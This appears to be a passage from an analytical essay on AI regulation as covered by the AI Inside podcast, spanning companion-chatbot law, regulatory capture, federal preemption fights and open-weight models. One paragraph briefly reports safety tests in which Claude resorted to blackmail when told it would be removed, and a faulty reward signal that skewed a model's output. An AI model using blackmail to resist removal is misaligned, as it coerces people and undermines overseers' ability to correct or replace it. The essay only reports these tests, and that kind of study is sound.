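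The law focuses especially on minors, for whom Jarvis's general rule about users is weakest. A lonely 14-year-old who asks a chatbot about suicide is both the user and the person in danger, and telling the child to check the output would be absurd. SB 243 instead puts the duty on the application's operator, which Jarvis's exception allows.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes a later bill that would make the operators' duties depend on actual knowledge that a user is a minor, which could give an operator a reason not to ask a user's age. The bill would also require operators to prevent sexually explicit output.

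Howell named "AI for companionship" among his themes of 2025 and expected "a budding surveillance problem" in 2026. Both concern what AI does to ordinary people, though neither is a view on SB 243.

### Bender and Hanna on guardrails

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, would start with the people AI companies overlook. The notes for *Emily Bender & Alex Hanna* (Howell and Jarvis, 2025) list a chapter of about five minutes called "Can We Build Effective AI Guardrails?" but don't include the answer. The summary in the notes mentions models that fail marginalised communities, smaller community-run projects, and an "urgent need for real accountability in the tech industry".

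Bender and Hanna were blunter elsewhere that month. Tech Policy Lab's *Duo critically analyzes AI claims in new book* (2025) describes them as arguing that the harm to the environment, employment and society justifies "a hard line against wide implementation". They also recommend "strategic refusal", or declining to use the tools. Refusal helps people who have a choice, but an applicant in Lyon can't refuse a chatbot the employer has chosen. Bender and Hanna share Jarvis's contempt for talk of AI doom, but their position would justify much more regulation than he has asked for.

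### Do the hosts favour rules on uses?

Jarvis has consistently opposed liability for whoever builds a general-purpose model, but he has not consistently supported rules on how the technology is used. He objected to the right to be forgotten and to Germany's hate-speech law, both of which concern what companies do with a service. When the World Economic Forum reported his doubts about controlling AI, his alternative was to bring in people from fields such as ethics, anthropology and psychology, not to pass a law.

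The show's labels fit with this. Whoever prepared the notes called SB 1047 "really bad", but listed the Tennessee, Illinois and California laws under ordinary headlines. The hosts may have objected less to those laws, or the notes may just have left out their criticism. There is too little from Howell to test his consistency.

Jeremy Howard of Answer.AI, quoted by Willison (2024), wants lawmakers to regulate what people do with AI in sensitive areas, among them criminal justice, medicine and essential infrastructure. His aim is to hold someone accountable for harmful uses while letting the technology advance. The EU's high-risk list includes much the same areas.

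Such rules miss problems that arise in the model itself, and Howell and Jarvis have covered several. In spring 2026 they spent five minutes on OpenAI's discovery that a faulty reward signal, the score a model is trained to increase, had made its AI keep mentioning goblins. This was harmless, but a company using the model could only work around it, while OpenAI could remove the cause.

A year earlier, the hosts had discussed tests in which Anthropic's Claude resorted to blackmail when told it would be removed. Anthropic later traced the behaviour to stories about evil AI in the training data. If that is right, separate rules for hiring, therapy and companionship would not address the cause. Jarvis's comparison with the printing press also fails here, because the books a press prints don't change how it works.

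Use-level rules are no better against theft. In April 2026 the hosts covered unauthorised access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking abilities. A rule about approved uses will not deter an intruder who means to commit a crime, so the protection has to come from the developer's security. This is why the EU's duties for models with systemic risk include security. These duties burden the developer before anyone has been hurt, which is hard to reconcile with Jarvis's demand for proof of harm, but security added after a theft can't protect anyone from the stolen copy.

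## Regulatory capture and the fight over federal and state law

Since 2024, AI Inside has covered two forms of the regulatory capture argument. The first is that costly rules, such as the EU's security duties, can protect large companies even if lawmakers meant to restrain them, because the companies already ahead are best able to pay for compliance. This can happen without any lobbying. The second is that companies write the rules themselves or block the ones they dislike.

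### Rules that only large firms can afford

Suppose a law costs every AI developer $2 million a year in legal fees and record-keeping. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.01% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $4 million would spend half and might have to close.

Howell and Jarvis began the series in January 2024 by interviewing Rich Skrenta, who ran Common Crawl, a foundation that archives the web and gives the copies away. One topic was the danger that limits on training data would leave AI to big companies. In *Journalism and AI*, the blog version of his Senate testimony, Jarvis wrote that the archive held 250 billion pages and had contributed to 10,000 research papers. AI companies also use it, and filtered text from Common Crawl made up most of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3.

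If publishers withdraw their pages from the archive, a university laboratory probably can't license them instead. Jarvis was disturbed that The New York Times had demanded that all its content be erased, including articles that had been freely available. He was "delighted" to find his own books in Books3, a data set used to train language models, because he writes partly to spread ideas. An author who lives on royalties may feel differently. A licensing rule would hurt small developers who can't afford to pay such an author, but that doesn't mean the author owes them the work for free.

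In March 2025 the hosts covered AB 412, a California bill that would have required developers of generative AI to track the copyrighted works they trained on and to tell copyright owners who asked whether their works were included. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said the bill would entrench Big Tech because a tiny company would face the same task as Google. The task is hard for any company because copyright covers nearly everything people write from the moment they write it, and no complete register exists.

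This objection is stronger than the similar one against SB 1047, which exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train. But legislators could fix AB 412 by exempting small developers or by asking for less detail, as the EU does in requiring only a summary of the training data. The foundation's argument was good against the bill as drafted but much weaker against disclosure in general.

### Firms that write the rules or block them

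In November 2024, Howell and Mike Elgan, standing in for Jarvis, discussed Anthropic's call for "targeted" regulation. Anthropic wanted governments to act within 18 months and to make AI companies publish their safety policies. It already published its own, so the rule would have required little extra work from it. California's SB 53 later imposed a similar duty, but only on large developers. A rule with that limit burdens rivals like OpenAI, Google and Meta but does not keep start-ups out.

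David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, has nevertheless kept accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his claim that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses fear of AI to get the government to pass rules that suit the company. On the same podcast, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei say that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. This is hearsay, and even if true, it would prove nothing about any particular law.

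Fortune's headline says that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is a fair answer to the worry about innovation, but an industry can thrive while regulation keeps newcomers out. Two companies build most of the world's large airliners, partly because certifying a new aircraft is expensive.

*Tech Agnostic (with Greg Epstein)* (Howell and Jarvis, 2025) includes about a minute and a half on OpenAI's policy blueprint, which the linked headline calls the company's "preferred version of AI regulation". OpenAI wanted national rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. It also wanted to keep training on publicly available material, including copyrighted works, a position Jarvis shared. Free training data helps academics who use Common Crawl, but it also saves OpenAI a lot of money.

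By April 2026, Howell and Jarvis were giving such proposals more time. They spent over nine minutes on OpenAI's industrial policy paper, then almost 13 on the company's purchase of a technology podcast. The two headlines they listed for the purchase called it "buying influence" and "so sleazy".

The segment on "flip-flopping" AI leaders, in May 2025, followed a marked change in Sam Altman's advice to the Senate. In 2023 he had suggested a new agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he said that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. Jarvis had explained Altman's earlier warnings partly as a wish to control resources, but that doesn't explain why Altman later dropped the idea of a licence. Perhaps OpenAI no longer needed one to stay ahead, or perhaps Altman could see that the new administration wouldn't create one. If asking for rules and campaigning against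 them both count as evidence of capture, the accusation has no substance until someone shows who would gain from a particular rule.

In September 2025 the hosts covered Meta's super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Meta meant to use it to support state candidates who were friendly to the AI industry, and so influence who would write the laws as well as what the laws would contain.

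### From the 99–1 vote to December 2026

State elections mattered to Meta because Congress had just failed to block states from regulating AI. Howell and Jarvis covered that attempt and later ones, but their notes contain no opinion attributed to either of them on any of the 2025 federal measures. The 2026 descriptions contain a few hints of their views.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Tene writes in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* that the ban would have halted more than 1,000 bills in state legislatures. Gross (2025) reports in *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* that Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn tried to save the ban by shortening it to five years and exempting laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses.

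Blackburn represents Tennessee, whose ELVIS Act is a law of that last kind. She soon abandoned the compromise and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in moving to delete the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to delete it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell said the Senate "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws".

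The White House published its AI Action Plan three weeks later. In it, the White House told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, which put pressure on states without overriding their laws. The plan also encouraged open-weight models, which Jarvis had defended before the Senate.

That autumn the show covered a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the 2024 hearing. It would require developers of the most advanced models to let the Department of Energy evaluate the models before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. Like the EU's security duties, this requirement is in some tension with Jarvis's demand for proof of harm, though he may consider testing a reasonable way to get that proof.

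On 11 December 2025, Trump tried again to restrain the states, this time with an executive order. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened some of the states' broadband funding. In *Trump's AI Preemption Executive Order*, Goodwin (2025) questions whether the administration could achieve by executive action what it had failed to get from Congress. A president can't cancel a state law by order. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires a valid federal rule, and the administration didn't have one that covered AI in general. For *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order*, Hendrix (2025) interviewed the law professor Olivier Sylvain, who had predicted that the order would be dead on arrival in court.

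In March 2026 the administration set out a national framework for Congress to turn into law. The hosts discussed it for nearly eight minutes, under a headline that described its aim as limiting "state power".

Then the White House seemed to change direction. On 7 May Howell and Jarvis spent almost ten minutes on a plan to vet frontier models before release. Their description calls it a "surprising policy reversal", because Trump had revoked Joe Biden's safety order on his first day in office. Three weeks later they covered the collapse of an expected order on AI. The newspaper headline they linked to said pressure from Silicon Valley "helped block" the order. Their own description says a lobbying campaign "killed" it, which gives the industry more of the responsibility. Trump signed a scaled-back order soon afterwards, and the hosts covered it last in their 4 June episode.

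State laws continued to apply in the meantime. In August 2026 Howell and Jarvis discussed a judge's refusal to pause Minnesota's ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. xAI had challenged the ban. They also linked to an article whose headline called the lawsuit good and the law "very badly drafted". A company could defeat a state law on free-speech grounds even if Congress never acts.

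As of early December 2026, Congress has passed neither a general law on frontier AI nor a general ban on state AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major bills that would each create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models. None of them would displace a stricter state law. The main proposals in Congress now favor regulation much more than those of summer 2025 did, but most binding rules for developers still come from the states.

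### The case for one national standard

Someone who fears regulatory capture could reasonably support preemption. Without it, a four-person company in Ohio that sells software nationally may have to follow the laws of every state where it has customers. The company can't hire lawyers to read them all, as Google can, so complying with fifty different laws is another fixed cost that favours large firms.

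a16z's *Who Regulates AI?* makes the broader case. a16z is the investment firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, so it has money in companies that would benefit. It complains that states introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in a single year, and that many would create paperwork about how developers build models instead of targeting harmful uses. That preference for use-level rules is close to Jarvis's, although he has little patience for Andreessen.

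A large state can also end up setting the rules for the rest of the country. If a developer can't practically train a separate model for California, it will follow California's rules everywhere, and Texans will be subject to a law passed by legislators they can't vote out.

The number of bills exaggerates the problem, since most bills never become law. States can also spare small companies by setting thresholds, as California did in SB 53. A worse defect of the 2025 ban was that it would have suspended state laws without replacing them with a national standard. Someone who accepted every argument for uniform rules could therefore still have voted against it, as 99 senators did.

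In a16z's *Beyond Preemption*, a guest says Congress and the White House treated the internet as a national matter in the 1990s, and asks for the same approach to AI. The comparison supports this less than it first appears to. Congress protected the young industry with Section 230 and a moratorium on state taxes on internet access, but it also passed rules on copyright and children's privacy online, and states kept enforcing their ordinary consumer laws.

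The best argument against preemption is that it would make lobbying easier, because a company would need to win only in Washington. The hosts describe a last-minute campaign in May 2026 that stopped a presidential order within days. To get the same result from the states, the industry would have to win in dozens of capitals, which is expensive even for Meta. People who worry about costly rules therefore have reason to want a single standard, but anyone worried about firms writing or blocking the rules has reason to leave some power with the states. A national law that set a minimum and let states go further would preserve that power, but it would also keep most of the patchwork of state rules.

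Neither host seems to have published a view on preemption. Jarvis asked the Senate to avoid splitting the internet along national borders. His argument could extend to state borders, but he was talking about countries.

### Jarvis and "AI communism"

A dispute in July 2026 provides the best evidence of how Jarvis applies the concern about regulatory capture. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model good enough to alarm Washington. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta signed a letter defending open weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls Anthropic the most notable omission and its statement on the subject ambiguous.

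Dean Ball took a more negative view of open models. In 2024 he had criticized SB 1047 because he thought it would stop companies from publishing them, and AI Inside had linked to his post. He had since worked in the White House and become OpenAI's head of strategic futures. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), he claims that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models, and that a world dominated by them ends in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI.

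The reasoning seems to be that a free model drives down the price of a rival that cost billions to train. Investors then stop paying for new models, and only governments still fund them. Truth on the Market objects that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. Companies often give one thing away to sell another. Nvidia, which released a new open model in August, sells the chips that such models run on, and Meta sells advertising. Ball may still be right that less money would go into the most expensive training runs, but that falls far short of a state monopoly.

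In BuzzMachine's *AI Communism*, Jarvis called the warning "more shrill" than the New York Post's alarm about the socialism of Zohran Mamdani, New York's mayor. He also responded to Ball on the show, where he "finds himself agreeing with Mark Zuckerberg of all people", according to the episode description. He seems to have sided with Meta because it was defending open models, as he had long done, and evidently not because he had come to admire the company.

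But companies that support open models have interests too. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, argues that self-interest "from all sides" has largely taken over the debate. Nvidia gains if thousands of companies run their own models, and Meta gains if OpenAI can't charge much for its models. Self-interest doesn't make Nvidia and Meta wrong about open weights, or Anthropic wrong when it asks for safety rules.

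On the same episode, the hosts spent over ten minutes on a proposed "kill switch" bill. Their description says the bill had a loophole that would exempt the incident that inspired it. Keen On's *Kill Bill or Kill Keith* accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of backing the bill "cynically" to preserve their dominance. Whether the bill would have that effect depends on which copies of a model a developer must be able to shut down. Requiring this for every copy would rule out open weights, but limiting it to the developer's own copies, as the final text of SB 1047 did, would still allow them.

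The show has been fairly even-handed about the companies. It mocked AI leaders for changing their minds about regulation, and it blamed Silicon Valley for killing an order that might have restrained the industry. Jarvis is less even-handed about training data. In *APIs for news*, he accuses news organisations of "lobbying for protectionist AI legislation". He seems much less troubled by OpenAI's campaign to keep using their articles without paying, though it is also self-interested. He could answer that free access helps small developers too, which is true, but publishers can say that a licensing law helps small newspapers.
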